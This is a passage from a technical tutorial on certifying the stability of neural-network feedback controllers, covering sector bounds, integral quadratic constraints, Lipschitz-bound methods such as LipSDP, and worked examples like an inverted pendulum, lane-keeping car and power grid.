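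The induction would fail with the set of states that respect the intervals in place of E, because a state can leave that set. Take the three-neuron policy from before, where neurons a and b receive x₁ and x₂, neuron c receives 2w_a − w_b, and u = −w_c. Let it control the unstable plant

x₁⁺ = 1.2x₁ − 0.3x₂ + 0.5u, x₂⁺ = 0.5x₂.

With half-widths of 1, the intervals allow states in the square |x₁| ≤ 1, |x₂| ≤ 1. At the corner (1, −1), all the sectors hold and the policy applies u = −0.98. The next state is (1.01, −0.5), which is outside the square, so neuron a's sector is no longer guaranteed.

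The disc of radius 1 does not have this problem. With P equal to the identity, the multipliers λ_a = 3, λ_b = 1.5 and λ_c = 0.5 satisfy condition 1, and condition 2 holds with equality. Every trajectory that starts in the disc therefore converges to zero. A short simulation suggests that the trajectory from (1, −1) also converges to zero, but this certificate doesn't cover it.

### Choosing the intervals

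Since each run of the solver needs fixed half-widths, Yin and colleagues suggest using one value δ for all first-layer neurons and searching over it. The full procedure is:

1. Find the equilibrium x* and run it through the network to record every neuron's input v*.
2. Choose δ and set the first-layer intervals to v* ± δ.
3. Propagate the intervals through the network and compute each neuron's local sector.
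4. Solve the SDP that minimises the trace of P subject to conditions 1 and 2.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 over a grid of values of δ, up to the largest for which the SDP has a solution, and keep the largest ellipsoid.

The three-neuron loop shows that a smaller δ tightens the sectors but leaves less room for the ellipsoid. For simplicity, the table uses only ellipses whose axes lie along x₁ and x₂.

| δ | Sector of a and b | Sector of c | Half-widths of a certified ellipse | Area |
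|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | [0.924, 1] | [0.636, 1] | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 1 | [0.762, 1] | [0.429, 1] | 1 and 1 | 3.1 |
| 1.5 | [0.603, 1] | [0.365, 1] | 1.5 and 1.22 | 5.8 |
| 1.6 | [0.576, 1] | [0.359, 1] | 1.6 and 0.75 | 3.8 |
| 1.7 | [0.550, 1] | [0.354, 1] | none | – |

The ellipse's area at first grows with δ, because the sectors are still tight enough for the ellipse to fill the available width. At δ = 1.6, condition 1 forces the ellipse to be narrow in the x₂ direction, and no axis-aligned ellipse can have an area above 4.1. At δ = 1.7, the sectors allow neuron a to have gain 0.550 and neuron c to have gain 0.354. With these gains and x₂ = 0, each step multiplies x₁ by 1.2 − 0.195, or about 1.005, so the class of loops allowed by the sectors includes an unstable one and no proof can exist.

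The other ellipsoids from the search are also valid certificates, so the union of all the ellipsoids lies inside the region of attraction. In the example, the ellipse for δ = 1.6 adds some states with x₁ between 1.5 and 1.6.

Minimising the trace of P is a convenient substitute for maximising the ellipsoid's volume. The trace is the sum of 1/a² over the semi-axes a, so the shortest axes contribute the most. An ellipse with semi-axes 0.5 and 10 has five times the area of the unit disc, but its trace is 4.01 and the disc's is 2, so minimising the trace would select the disc. The result also depends on units, since measuring one coordinate in centimetres instead of metres changes its weight in the sum by a factor of 10,000.

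A numerical solver cannot enforce a strict inequality such as "negative definite" exactly. Yin and colleagues therefore require the matrix in condition 1 to be at most −10⁻⁶ times the identity, or else solve the non-strict version and check afterwards that the inequality holds strictly. *Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction* (Harting, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) describes semidefinite programs of this kind as prone to numerical issues. One safeguard is to substitute the returned P and λ into both conditions and check the eigenvalues separately.

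### Plants that are not exactly linear

Real plants are rarely linear, and engineers rarely know them exactly. The second theorem of Yin and colleagues moves whatever is nonlinear or unknown into a separate block Δ:

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B₁d(k) + B₂u(k), with d = Δ(y),

where y is a linear combination of x, d and u. The block can stand for a nonlinear force, a time delay or actuator dynamics that the model leaves out. The proof uses only one fact about it, which is that y and d satisfy a known hard IQC, with filter Ψ, filter output r and matrix M. The theorem places the equilibrium at zero and assumes that Δ maps the zero signal to zero.

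The filter has an internal state ψ, so V now depends on the combined state ζ = (x, ψ). Condition 1 gains a third term, rᵀMr, and the matrix in that condition now acts on (x, ψ, w, d). Condition 2 pads each row Wᵢ with zeros because ψ is not an input to the network.

V can now rise at individual steps, so knowing that ζ(k) is in the ellipsoid is no longer enough to show that ζ(k+1) is. The induction therefore assumes that the combined state has been in the ellipsoid at every step from 0 to k, and assumes nothing about later steps. All the sectors then hold at those steps, and summing the inequality from condition 1 over them gives V(ζ(k+1)) ≤ V(ζ(0)) ≤ 1.

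The filter's memory ψ starts at zero, so the certified starting states are the slice of the ellipsoid at ψ = 0, given by xᵀP_x x ≤ 1, where P_x is the block of P corresponding to x. Once ψ is nonzero, x can leave this slice while ζ remains in the full ellipsoid. Condition 2 allows for this by using the inverse of the full P to bound the neurons' inputs over every x that occurs in the ellipsoid.

Many matrices M usually give valid IQCs for the same Δ. If LMIs describe the allowed set of M, the solver can choose M together with P and λ, and the problem stays convex. The objective becomes the trace of P_x, since only the slice matters.

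### The off-by-one IQC

This extended state also allows better descriptions of the neurons. For example, if a tanh neuron's input stays at 1, its local sector [0.762, 1] still allows an output of 0.762 at one step and 1 at the next, even though the same input always produces the same output.

The off-by-one IQC of Lessard and colleagues restricts such jumps. Suppose that the slope of the activation stays between m and L, and that its equilibrium is at zero. Then for every k the running total of

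(w(k) − m v(k)) · (L(v(k) − v(k−1)) − (w(k) − w(k−1)))

is nonnegative, where v and w are zero before the first step. With m = 0 and without the last bracket, this is essentially the inequality for nondecreasing functions from the previous section. The last bracket adds the upper limit on the slope.

The proof again uses a telescoping sum. Let r = w − m v, and let g(v) be the area under r between 0 and v. Lessard and colleagues show that each term is at least the increase in (L − m)g(v) − r²/2 since the previous step. This expression starts at zero and is never negative, because the area under a function whose slope is at most L − m is at least r²/(2(L − m)) when the function reaches height r. The running total is therefore never negative.

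For tanh on the interval from −1 to 1, the slope is smallest at the ends, where it is about 0.420, and largest at zero, where it is 1. With m = 0.420 and L = 1, the impossible outputs 0.762 and 1 contribute 0.081 and −0.138, for a total of −0.057, so the constraint rules them out. In the opposite order, they contribute 0 and 0.081, so the constraint allows them. But if the output then returns to 1, the next term is −0.138 and the total becomes negative. The IQC therefore limits how a gain can vary over time without forcing it to be a fixed function of the input.

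The lower slope limit, 0.420, is smaller than the lower sector limit, 0.762, because the curve's tangent at the end of the interval is flatter than the line from the origin to that point. Neither constraint makes the other redundant, so Yin and colleagues use both, with separate multipliers.

The filter makes the SDP larger because it must store one number per neuron to compare successive steps. With four plant states and 64 neurons, P grows from 4 × 4 to 68 × 68, or from 10 free entries to 2,346, not counting any memory that the IQC for Δ needs.

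### The inverted pendulum

Yin and colleagues tested the method on two simulated plants. The first is a pendulum of mass 0.15 kg and length 0.5 m that a motor must balance upright. Its state is the angle θ and its rate of change. The policy has two layers of 32 tanh neurons. They trained it with policy gradient, a form of reinforcement learning in which the policy samples actions at random around a mean and gradually shifts towards those that work well. The certified controller always outputs the mean.

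Besides the network, the loop contains two nonlinearities:

- Gravity pulls with a torque proportional to sin θ. They write sin θ as θ − Δ(θ), keep θ in the linear plant, and treat Δ(θ) = θ − sin θ as the uncertain block. For |θ| ≤ 0.73 radians, Δ lies in the sector [0, 0.087] and its slope lies in [0, 0.2548]. An off-by-one IQC and a local sector describe it.
- The motor's torque cannot exceed 0.7 Nm. Let ū be the largest command that the network can give while its first-layer inputs stay in their intervals, which interval propagation provides. If ū exceeds 0.7, the clipped command lies in the sector [0.7/ū, 1].

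With δ = 0.1, the SDP had a solution. The first-layer inputs and θ stay within their assumed limits everywhere in the resulting ellipse, so the stability guarantee is consistent with those assumptions. Local sector bounds were sufficient for the network's neurons.

The limit on θ means that the certified angles cannot exceed 0.73 radians, or 42 degrees. A torque of 0.7 Nm can hold this pendulum still at up to about 72 degrees from upright, but this does not show that the policy can recover from such angles. The certificate also applies to a discretised model with a time step of 0.02 seconds, so it holds for the continuous pendulum only insofar as the discretisation is accurate.

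### The vehicle

The second plant is a car that must follow a lane at 28 m/s. Its four states are its distance from the lane edge, its heading error, and the rates of change of both. The policy, trained with policy gradient, again has two layers of 32 tanh neurons. It outputs the steering angle, which saturates at 30 degrees. Training used roads of varying curvature, but the analysis assumes a straight road.

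Here the uncertain block represents the steering actuator. The car receives the commanded angle plus an error signal. The error is the output of an unknown stable linear system driven by the command, and at each frequency its amplitude can be up to 10% of the command's, with any phase shift. A single certificate has to cover all such actuators.

Yin and colleagues solved the SDP once with local sectors alone and once with off-by-one IQCs added for the neurons. The first two rows of the table are for δ = 0.6.

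| | Local sectors only | With off-by-one IQCs |
|---|---|---|
| Trace of P_x | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Determinant of P_x⁻¹ | 3.2 × 10⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁶ |
| Largest δ that works | 0.67 | 1.4 |
| First-layer sector at that δ | [0.873, 1] | [0.632, 1] |

An ellipsoid's volume is proportional to the square root of the determinant of P_x⁻¹; the paper incorrectly describes it as proportional to the determinant itself. The region's volume therefore grew by a factor of about 1.85, not 3.4. In four dimensions, that is about 17% in each direction on average.

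The increase in the largest workable δ is more striking, from 0.67 with local sectors alone to 1.4 with off-by-one IQCs. With local sectors alone, the proof fails once the first-layer gains can fall below 0.873, whereas with off-by-one IQCs it tolerates gains down to 0.632. The volume comparison keeps δ at 0.6, so it may understate what the second test can certify. The policy was the same in both runs, so at least for δ between 0.67 and 1.4, the first proof failed because of how it described the neurons, not because of the loop itself. Other researchers have since tried richer multipliers on the same vehicle.

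### What recent papers keep

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still use most of this method. Biazetto and colleagues keep the matrix N, the local sectors and the condition that fits an ellipsoid inside the allowed states, but they work in continuous time and train the network together with its certificate. A continuous-time proof replaces induction over time steps with the observation that a state leaving the ellipsoid would have to cross its boundary, where the sectors still hold and V is therefore decreasing. Montazeri and Siami use the extended state, hard IQCs and local sectors as a benchmark for their own method. *Discrete-Time Stability Analysis of ReLU Feedback Systems via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (2025) also builds on hard IQCs for slope-restricted functions.

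If every activation satisfies its sector for all inputs, the intervals and condition 2 are unnecessary, and a successful proof covers every starting state. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) derives global certificates this way, but notes that unstable plants with hard actuator limits still need regional certificates. The one-neuron loop is an example. Its control input is bounded, so no certificate could cover all starting states.

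*Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) also uses the global sector [0, 1], for a policy that steers a small vehicle. It keeps the quadratic V and one multiplier per neuron. But the condition as printed cannot hold for the paper's vehicle model. The global sector allows every neuron to output zero, so V would have to decrease even with no steering correction. Without correction, a vehicle driving parallel to its path stays at the same distance from it, so V stays constant for every choice of P. The car in Yin and colleagues' experiment behaves the same way, but their local sectors exclude the zero output.

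*Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Montazeri Hedesh, Wafi and Siami, 2025) tests the original method on an unstable plant with two states. The method took 1.03 seconds and certified a smaller region than both methods the paper proposes, which apply to systems whose states never become negative. The paper's fastest method, which uses a single sector for the whole network, took half a millisecond. The largest region came from a method that enlarges an ellipse until V stops decreasing somewhere on its boundary. But the algorithm checks V only at sampled boundary points, so its region lacks the guarantee that conditions 1 and 2 provide.

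## Can a policy be certified without knowing its weights?

The certificates in the previous section contain the network's weight matrices, so each one covers a single trained network, and one has to solve the SDP again whenever training changes the weights. In *Stability-Certified Reinforcement Learning*, Jin and Lavaei (2018) proposed a certificate that does not use the weights. It describes the entire policy by lower and upper bounds on each of its partial derivatives, and it covers every policy within those bounds, whatever its architecture, including one that reinforcement learning is still changing.

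### Splitting an action into contributions

Take a policy with two inputs and one action, with π(0, 0) = 0. Changing one input at a time gives

π(x₁, x₂) = [π(x₁, x₂) − π(0, x₂)] + [π(0, x₂) − π(0, 0)].

Call the two brackets q₁ and q₂. Only x₁ changes in the first bracket, so by the mean value theorem q₁ = δ₁x₁, where δ₁ is the value of ∂π/∂x₁ at some point along the way. If that derivative always lies in [α₁, β₁], then

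(q₁ − α₁x₁)(β₁x₁ − q₁) ≥ 0,

which is the sector inequality again, now for one input's contribution to the action instead of for a neuron. The same holds for q₂.

A policy with several actions has one contribution qᵢⱼ for each action i and input j, and action i is the sum of its contributions. Jin and Lavaei give each inequality its own multiplier λᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and add them:

Σ λᵢⱼ(qᵢⱼ − αᵢⱼxⱼ)(βᵢⱼxⱼ − qᵢⱼ) ≥ 0.

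The q's replace the neuron outputs w used in the earlier LMIs. With 15 states and 4 actions there are 60 of them, however many neurons the network has. A ReLU network has no derivative at its kinks, but the argument still works if the bounds cover the slopes on both sides.

### Comparison with a single Lipschitz bound

A cruder description uses one number. A policy is L-Lipschitz if |π(x) − π(y)| ≤ L|x − y| for all x and y, and the smallest such L is its Lipschitz constant. Jin and Lavaei compare the two descriptions on the function with outputs

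f₁ = tanh(0.5x₁) − ax₁ and f₂ = sin(x₂),

where a is unknown but at most 0.1 in magnitude. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, because of the sine. The derivative bounds say more. The slope of f₁ in x₁ lies in [−0.1, 0.6], the slope of f₂ in x₂ lies in [−1, 1], and the two cross-derivatives are zero.

Suppose these outputs drive the plant dx₁/dt = −0.8x₁ + f₁, dx₂/dt = −1.1x₂ + f₂. Some 1-Lipschitz policies, such as f₁ = x₁, destabilise it, so the Lipschitz constant alone cannot certify stability. With the derivative bounds, f₁ has gain at most 0.6 and f₂ has gain at most 1, and V = x₁² + x₂² always decreases.

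Jin and Lavaei present the Lipschitz constraint as a special case of their constraint on partial derivatives, but this is true only for a policy with one input and one action. The function x₁ + x₂ has both partial derivatives equal to 1 and a Lipschitz constant of √2, so bounding each derivative by 1 does not make a policy 1-Lipschitz. Since both constraints are quadratic in x and q, an LMI can include both.

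### The stability theorem

The loop is in continuous time:

dx/dt = Ax + B(π(x) + e).

Here e is the random exploration that reinforcement learning adds to the actions. The theorem assumes that the plant is stable without the policy, that the loop is well-posed, and that the policy's derivatives respect their bounds. It then asks for a positive semidefinite P, nonnegative multipliers and a number γ > 0 such that, with V = xᵀPx,

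dV/dt + Σ λᵢⱼ(qᵢⱼ − αᵢⱼxⱼ)(βᵢⱼxⱼ − qᵢⱼ) < γ|e|² − |x|²/γ

for every nonzero (x, q, e). As with the dissipation inequality in the section on IQCs, it follows that the energy of x up to any time, starting from rest, is at most γ² times the energy of e. For fixed γ the condition is an LMI, so Jin and Lavaei start with a small γ and raise it until the solver finds a solution. A second theorem adds a nonlinear or uncertain part of the plant, described by a hard IQC.

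The proof uses the derivative bounds separately at each instant, so the weights may change during operation. Every version of the policy must satisfy the bounds and output zero at the equilibrium. Training that shifts a bias can break the second condition even if all the derivatives stay within their bounds.

The assumption of a stable plant is hard to avoid in practice. If every interval [αᵢⱼ, βᵢⱼ] contains zero, the class includes the zero policy, so an unstable plant cannot be certified, as with the global sector [0, 1]. Jin and Lavaei argue that many physical systems already have a stabilising controller, so reinforcement learning only has to improve performance. If a system has none, the engineer has to design one first.

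Their proof doesn't use the assumption, though, and bounds that exclude zero can certify a policy for an unstable plant. For dx/dt = x + u with the policy's derivative between −3 and −2, P = 1, λ = 0.4 and γ = 6 satisfy the inequality. But an untrained network is unlikely to meet such bounds.

If the derivative bounds hold only in some region of states, the theorem alone is not enough to certify the policy because, unlike Yin and colleagues' result, it has no condition that keeps the state in that region. One has to prove separately that the state stays there or use bounds that hold everywhere.

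### What a failed search means here

Jin and Lavaei also analyse how conservative their test is. They define a surrogate loop in which each contribution qᵢⱼ comes from a separate component, of which only the sector is known. Any policy within the derivative bounds splits into such components, so if the surrogate loop is stable for every choice of components, the real loop is stable for every such policy. They then prove a converse for the LMI, showing that it has a solution whenever the surrogate loop is stable for every choice of components.

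The proof resembles that of the S-lemma, with signals in place of vectors. Each signal q that enters the plant gives one vector, whose entries are the totals over time of the sector expressions. If one of two such signals is delayed for a long time, they barely overlap, so the totals for their sum are almost exactly the sums of their separate totals. The set of attainable vectors is therefore convex, up to its boundary. If the surrogate loop is robustly stable, this set keeps a positive distance from the vectors with no negative entry, so a separating plane again supplies the multipliers. Megretsky and Treil's lossless S-procedure relies on this delay argument.

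The test is therefore exact for the surrogate, and any remaining conservatism comes from replacing the policy with the surrogate. The components in the proof act on entire signals and satisfy their sector bounds only in total energy, so they can have memory, which a feed-forward policy lacks. They also don't have to come from a single function with bounded derivatives. With one measurement and one action, the surrogate keeps the sector bound but drops the slope restriction. In the saturation example from the section on IQCs, the test would reduce to the circle criterion and certify stability only up to a gain of about 8.12, although the loop is stable at every positive gain.

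Some of this loss is unavoidable while a policy is in training. If the weights may change at any moment, the policy could be u = K(t)x with any gains inside the bounds, varying arbitrarily fast. A memoryless surrogate can behave no worse than that. The loss matters more after training, because the finished policy is a fixed function and the test doesn't use that fact.

### Flight formation and a power grid

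Jin and Lavaei tested the method on two simulated systems, each already stabilised by a linear controller. In the first, four aircraft must keep set distances from each other, and each aircraft's policy receives only the gaps to its neighbours. In the second, generators in a model of the New England power grid adjust their mechanical power to restore the grid's frequency after a disturbance, using the angles and frequencies of certain other generators.

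The table gives the largest Lipschitz constant l for which they could certify stability.

| What the certificate assumes about the policy | Aircraft | Power grid |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant at most l | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Each derivative within ±l, and zero for inputs the policy does not receive | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Also, the derivatives keep the signs seen in training | 2.5 | 1.1 |

The second row shows the value of sparsity. In the formation, the two outer aircraft see one gap each and the two inner ones see two, so only 6 of the 60 partial derivatives can differ from zero. For the grid, the step from 0.4 to 0.6 is a 50% increase, not a doubling as the paper describes it.

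The trained policies also performed better than the linear controllers alone, lowering the cost from 58.3 to 41.0 for the aircraft and from 50.8 to 23.9 for the grid. When Jin and Lavaei trained the grid policies without limiting their Lipschitz constants, performance was at first slightly better than with the limit. It began to decline after about 500 iterations, and the policies eventually lost all the improvement from training while their Lipschitz constants kept growing. This is one experiment, but it suggests that the limit can help training as well as the proof.

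These certificates assume that the state stays within a certain range. The aircraft certificate treats sin θ − θ as a function with slope in [−1, 0], which requires roll angles within 90 degrees, and the grid certificate assumes that the generators' angles differ by at most 60 degrees. The paper does not prove that trajectories stay within these limits.

### Do observed signs prove a bound?

The last row of the table depends on monitoring the policy's derivatives during training. If the derivative of an aircraft's action with respect to an input had been positive in recent training iterations, Jin and Lavaei replaced its interval [−l, l] with one like [−0.1l, l]. In the grid, they saw derivatives stay within [−0.1, 1] or [−1, 0.1] throughout training.

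This does not prove a bound, because the theorem requires the derivative to stay in its interval at every state the loop might reach, and the monitor only checks states visited in training. For example, a small ReLU network can compute π(x) = x − 3 max(0, x − 3), whose slope is 1 below x = 3 and −2 above it. If training never goes beyond x = 3, the monitor only records a slope of 1. The figures 2.5 and 1.1 are therefore best read as what one could certify if the signs were proved. The figures in the first two rows don't have this problem, because one can enforce a Lipschitz limit by shrinking the weights whenever a proven upper bound on the Lipschitz constant exceeds it, and the missing inputs are not connected to the policy.

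The signs of a policy's partial derivatives can sometimes be proved from its weights. In the three-neuron policy used earlier, u = −tanh(2 tanh(x₁) − tanh(x₂)), the chain rule gives a derivative with respect to x₁ of −2 times the product of two slopes of tanh. Each slope lies in [0, 1], so the derivative lies in [−2, 0] at every state. The derivative with respect to x₂ lies in [0, 1] for the same reason. In a larger network, many paths lead from an input to an action, and the product of the weights is usually positive along some paths and negative along others. Adding up the positive and negative contributions separately still gives valid bounds on the derivative, but they are often loose.

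The stability proof therefore does not require the weights, but someone given a trained network still needs them to check that it belongs to the certified class.

### Products of layer norms

The simplest bound on a network's Lipschitz constant is the product of the norms of its weight matrices, where the norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. Activations with slopes in [0, 1] never increase the distance between two inputs, so they contribute a factor of 1. For the three-neuron policy, the product is √5, or about 2.24. The bound is exact because the gradient at the origin is (−2, 1), whose length is √5.

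The product of the layer norms usually overestimates the Lipschitz constant, because the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the one the next layer responds to most. For f(x) = tanh(2x) − tanh(x), the first layer has norm √5 and the last has norm √2, so the product is about 3.16, while the true Lipschitz constant is 1.

### LipSDP

A better bound comes from the S-procedure. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, compare two runs of the same network on different inputs. Let Δx be the difference between the inputs, and Δv and Δw the differences between a neuron's inputs and outputs in the two runs. If the activation has slopes in [0, 1], then

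Δw(Δv − Δw) ≥ 0.

This is an incremental quadratic constraint, meaning that it applies to differences between values rather than to the values themselves. The Lipschitz property, L²|Δx|² − |Δf|² ≥ 0, is another. LipSDP searches for nonnegative multipliers with which the first constraint implies the Lipschitz inequality. The resulting LMI is linear in L² and the multipliers, and the SDP minimises L².

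For f(x) = tanh(2x) − tanh(x), one can verify the answer by hand. Multiplying out shows that

4Δx² − (Δw₁ − Δw₂)² = 2Δw₁(2Δx − Δw₁) + 4Δw₂(Δx − Δw₂) + (2Δx − Δw₁ − Δw₂)² + 2Δw₂².

The first two terms on the right are the neurons' constraints with weights 2 and 4, and the others are squares. The left side is therefore nonnegative, which proves that L = 2 is a valid bound.

LipSDP cannot go below 2 here because it ignores biases. A large bias on the second neuron saturates it, and the network's slope at zero is then almost 2. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) constructs tanh and ReLU networks with one hidden layer whose true Lipschitz constant ranges from zero to a value proportional to the layer's width when only the biases change. Any method that ignores biases must return a bound that covers the largest of these values, even when the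 network's true constant is zero.

The original paper offered three versions of LipSDP, with one multiplier per layer, one per neuron, or additional multipliers for pairs of neurons. The third was supposed to be the most accurate, but *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) proved that its bounds can be false. The counterexample is a two-neuron network that closely follows a cosine, so its Lipschitz constant is about 1, but the third version "certifies" bounds arbitrarily close to zero.

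The mistake was to apply the slope restriction to the changes in two different neurons. Suppose one ReLU's input rises from −1.5 to 0 while another's rises from 0 to 1. The first input changes more, but its output stays at 0, while the second output rises by 1. Each neuron satisfies the slope restriction on its own, but the paired inequality fails. It is still valid to compare the values of two neurons in a single run, as in the earlier section on network constraints. Pauli and colleagues restored the theorem by allowing only one multiplier per neuron.

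In *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization*, Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab (2020) replace the Lipschitz inequality with any incremental quadratic inequality the user chooses, and prove it over a region of inputs. For one input and one output, with the other inputs held fixed, the inequality (Δf − αΔx)(βΔx − Δf) ≥ 0 bounds the partial derivative between α and β. This could prove the derivative's sign, which monitoring does not. The decrease of a quadratic Lyapunov function is also an inequality of this type, so the stability LMI for a known network and LipSDP are the same computation with different target inequalities.

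### Lipschitz bounds in 2025 and 2026

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so researchers are looking for methods that come close to LipSDP's accuracy with less computation. ECLipsE, a leading method, replaces LipSDP's single large LMI with a small SDP for each layer, so its computation time grows only linearly with depth. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, extend it to regions of inputs by tightening each neuron's slope limits within the region. For very small regions, their bounds come close to the norm of the network's derivative at the centre. Their method can also bound the effect of a chosen input on a chosen output, which limits the size of a single partial derivative, as Jin and Lavaei's test requires, but not its sign.

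The product of norms remains competitive in some cases. If one multiplies a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divides its outgoing weights by the same number, the network computes the same function but the layer norms change. Kuang and colleagues searched for the scaling that minimises the product. These are their results for a three-layer ReLU network trained to recognise handwritten digits:

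| Method | Lipschitz bound | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Product of norms | 26.78 | – |
| Product of norms after rescaling | 21.94 | 31 seconds |
| ECLipsE | 17.88 | 4 minutes 46 seconds |

Rescaling alone thus accounts for more than half of ECLipsE's improvement. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, a 2025 paper on faster variants, also acknowledges that methods based on LipSDP still scale much worse than the product.

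Even a tight Lipschitz bound on the policy leaves out how the policy interacts with the plant. In *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026) measured how much this omission weakens the certificate for a simulated spacecraft that docks with another. A tanh network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons adds a correction to a stabilising linear controller, and each thruster's gain may be off by up to 5%. They bounded how strongly a change in the thrust disturbance can affect the spacecraft's motion, so a smaller bound is a better certificate.

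The full SDP, with every layer's weights, gave 1.15. Using only the network's Lipschitz constant gave 1.79 with the most accurate estimate and between 1.96 and 2.10 with faster estimates. Wang and colleagues also propose a compromise that compresses the earlier layers with a Lipschitz method but lets the solver adjust how the network's description fits the plant. This gave 1.23.

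## How close to the true stability limit can the test come?

Even an LMI that contains every weight of a network can fail to certify a stable loop, for three reasons. The constraints may admit functions that behave worse than the network. There may be no S-procedure multipliers that prove a true claim, as in the earlier counterexample with two constraints. And there may be no quadratic V that decreases at every step, even when the loop is stable for every function the constraints admit.

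One way to ease the third problem is to let V rise on some steps. *Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time ReLU Recurrent Neural Networks* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2024) requires V only to be lower after N steps than before them. For the matrix M from the first section, with rows (0.5, 1) and (0, 0.5), one step can increase the squared length of the state. But any three steps together reduce the squared length of every state by at least 40%, so squared length can still prove stability. For a linear loop one could choose a better P instead, but a nonlinear loop may not have one. Constraints with memory help similarly, because V then depends on the neurons' past values as well as on the plant's state.

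Most research has gone into the first two problems, and the approach is to give the solver more inequalities to weight.

### Inequalities that link two neurons

In the tests so far, each neuron's sector inequality had its own multiplier, and no term multiplied one neuron's signals by another's. In their 2021 paper on networks in feedback loops, Pauli and colleagues drop this restriction. They write the neurons' gains as a diagonal matrix Δ, so that w = Δv. Any symmetric matrix Π then gives a valid constraint if

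(v, Δv)ᵀ Π (v, Δv) ≥ 0

for every v and every Δ with gains inside the sectors. Such a Π is a full-block multiplier. The matrix S(λ), with one multiplier per neuron, is the special case in which all four blocks of Π are diagonal and have a fixed pattern.

An inequality from Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations*, shows what this adds. They prove it for changes in the signals of two ReLU neurons, but the argument works for any two neurons in the sector [0, 1]:

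(v₁ − v₂)² + 2w₁w₂ ≥ 0.

The left side is linear in each neuron's gain, so it is smallest at a corner, where each gain is 0 or 1. At three of the four corners it equals (v₁ − v₂)², and at the fourth it equals v₁² + v₂².

We cannot prove this with separate multipliers for the two sector inequalities. If we set v₁ = v₂ = v and subtract 2λ₁w₁(v − w₁) and 2λ₂w₂(v − w₂) from the left side, the only term that contains v is −2v(λ₁w₁ + λ₂w₂). A large v can make this term as negative as we like unless both multipliers are zero. With zero multipliers, the inequality would have to hold for all values of the variables, but it fails at v₁ = v₂ = 0, w₁ = 1, w₂ = −1.

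For a fixed V, full-block multipliers eliminate the S-procedure's loss. By a standard result of robust control, if V decreases for every combination of gains in the sectors, this can be proved with some full-block multiplier Π. But Π is hard to compute. For 64 neurons, it has 8,256 free entries, compared with 64 for a diagonal multiplier, and checking it at every corner would take 2⁶⁴ (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹) matrix inequalities. Pauli and colleagues leave more scalable versions to future work and use only diagonal multipliers in their largest experiment.

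### Comparing outputs with later inputs

That experiment tests a different improvement. The off-by-one IQC compares a neuron's output with its current input and the one before. A general Zames–Falb multiplier in discrete time is a list of numbers mⱼ, one for each time shift j. They must satisfy mⱼ ≤ 0 for j ≠ 0, and their sum must be at least zero. If φ never decreases and φ(0) = 0, then the total over time of

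w(k) · (m₀v(k) + Σ mⱼv(k − j))

is nonnegative. Positive shifts pair an output with earlier inputs and negative shifts pair it with later ones. A multiplier with negative shifts is acausal, but a real filter can still implement it by storing each output until the later inputs arrive.

A Lyapunov proof needs this constraint to be hard, and Pauli and colleagues show that it is, even when it uses future values. Up to any time T, the running total has the form vᵀMw, where v and w now list one neuron's values at successive steps. The off-diagonal entries of M are nonpositive, and every row and column has a nonnegative sum because stopping at T drops only nonpositive entries. Matrices with these two properties are called doubly hyperdominant. In 1968 Willems and Brockett showed that such matrices satisfy vᵀMφ(v) ≥ 0 for every nondecreasing φ with φ(0) = 0.

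Pauli and colleagues tested the same vehicle and trained policy as Yin and colleagues. For each type of multiplier, they searched for the interval half-width δ that gives the smallest trace, and hence roughly the largest ellipsoid.

| | Static | Causal Zames–Falb | Acausal Zames–Falb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest trace | 3.84 | 2.73 | 2.70 |
| Largest δ that works | 0.67 | 1.47 | 1.51 |
| Unknowns | 98 | 2,754 | 9,442 |
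| Computing time | 0.9 s | 124 s | 2,095 s |

The causal multipliers store one past step, so they are the off-by-one IQCs that Yin and colleagues used. Compared with static multipliers, the causal ones would lengthen each axis of the ellipsoid by about 19%, if all the axes grew in proportion. Looking one step ahead as well would add only about 0.6% and take 17 times as long to compute. Most of that time goes into handling a larger P, because the acausal filter stores two numbers per neuron instead of one. With 64 neurons and four plant states, P alone has at least 8,778 free entries.

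The small improvement does not show that the certified region is nearly as large as it could be. Pauli and colleagues do not estimate the true region of attraction, and all three tests treat the 64 neurons separately and use the same interval propagation.

### Identical activations

Doubly hyperdominant matrices also work across neurons that share an activation function. For two such neurons, the basic inequality is

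(v₁ − v₂)(w₁ − w₂) ≥ 0,

which means that the neuron with the larger input cannot have the smaller output. Pauli and colleagues compare three options: no links between neurons, links within each layer, and links across the whole network. With two layers of 32 neurons and one step of memory in each direction, these need 192, 6,144 and 12,288 multipliers.

One comparison used a linearised pendulum and a bias-free policy with two layers of five tanh neurons. Without links between neurons, the Zames–Falb multipliers barely improved on the static test. With links, the certified region was significantly larger. For this loop, knowing that the neurons are identical helped much more than knowing how each one behaves over time.

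Biases remove this advantage because neurons with different equilibrium inputs no longer share one function when their inputs and outputs are measured from the equilibrium. Suppose two tanh neurons have equilibrium inputs 0 and 1. If their inputs rise by 1 and 1.1, their outputs rise by 0.762 and 0.209, so the neuron with the larger change in input has the smaller change in output.

The comparison still holds for the original, unshifted values, but it adds nothing to the proof. At the equilibrium, (v₁ − v₂)(w₁ − w₂) = 1 × 0.762, which is positive, while the change in V and all the sector terms are zero. The weighted sum must not be positive there, so the multiplier on the comparison must be zero.

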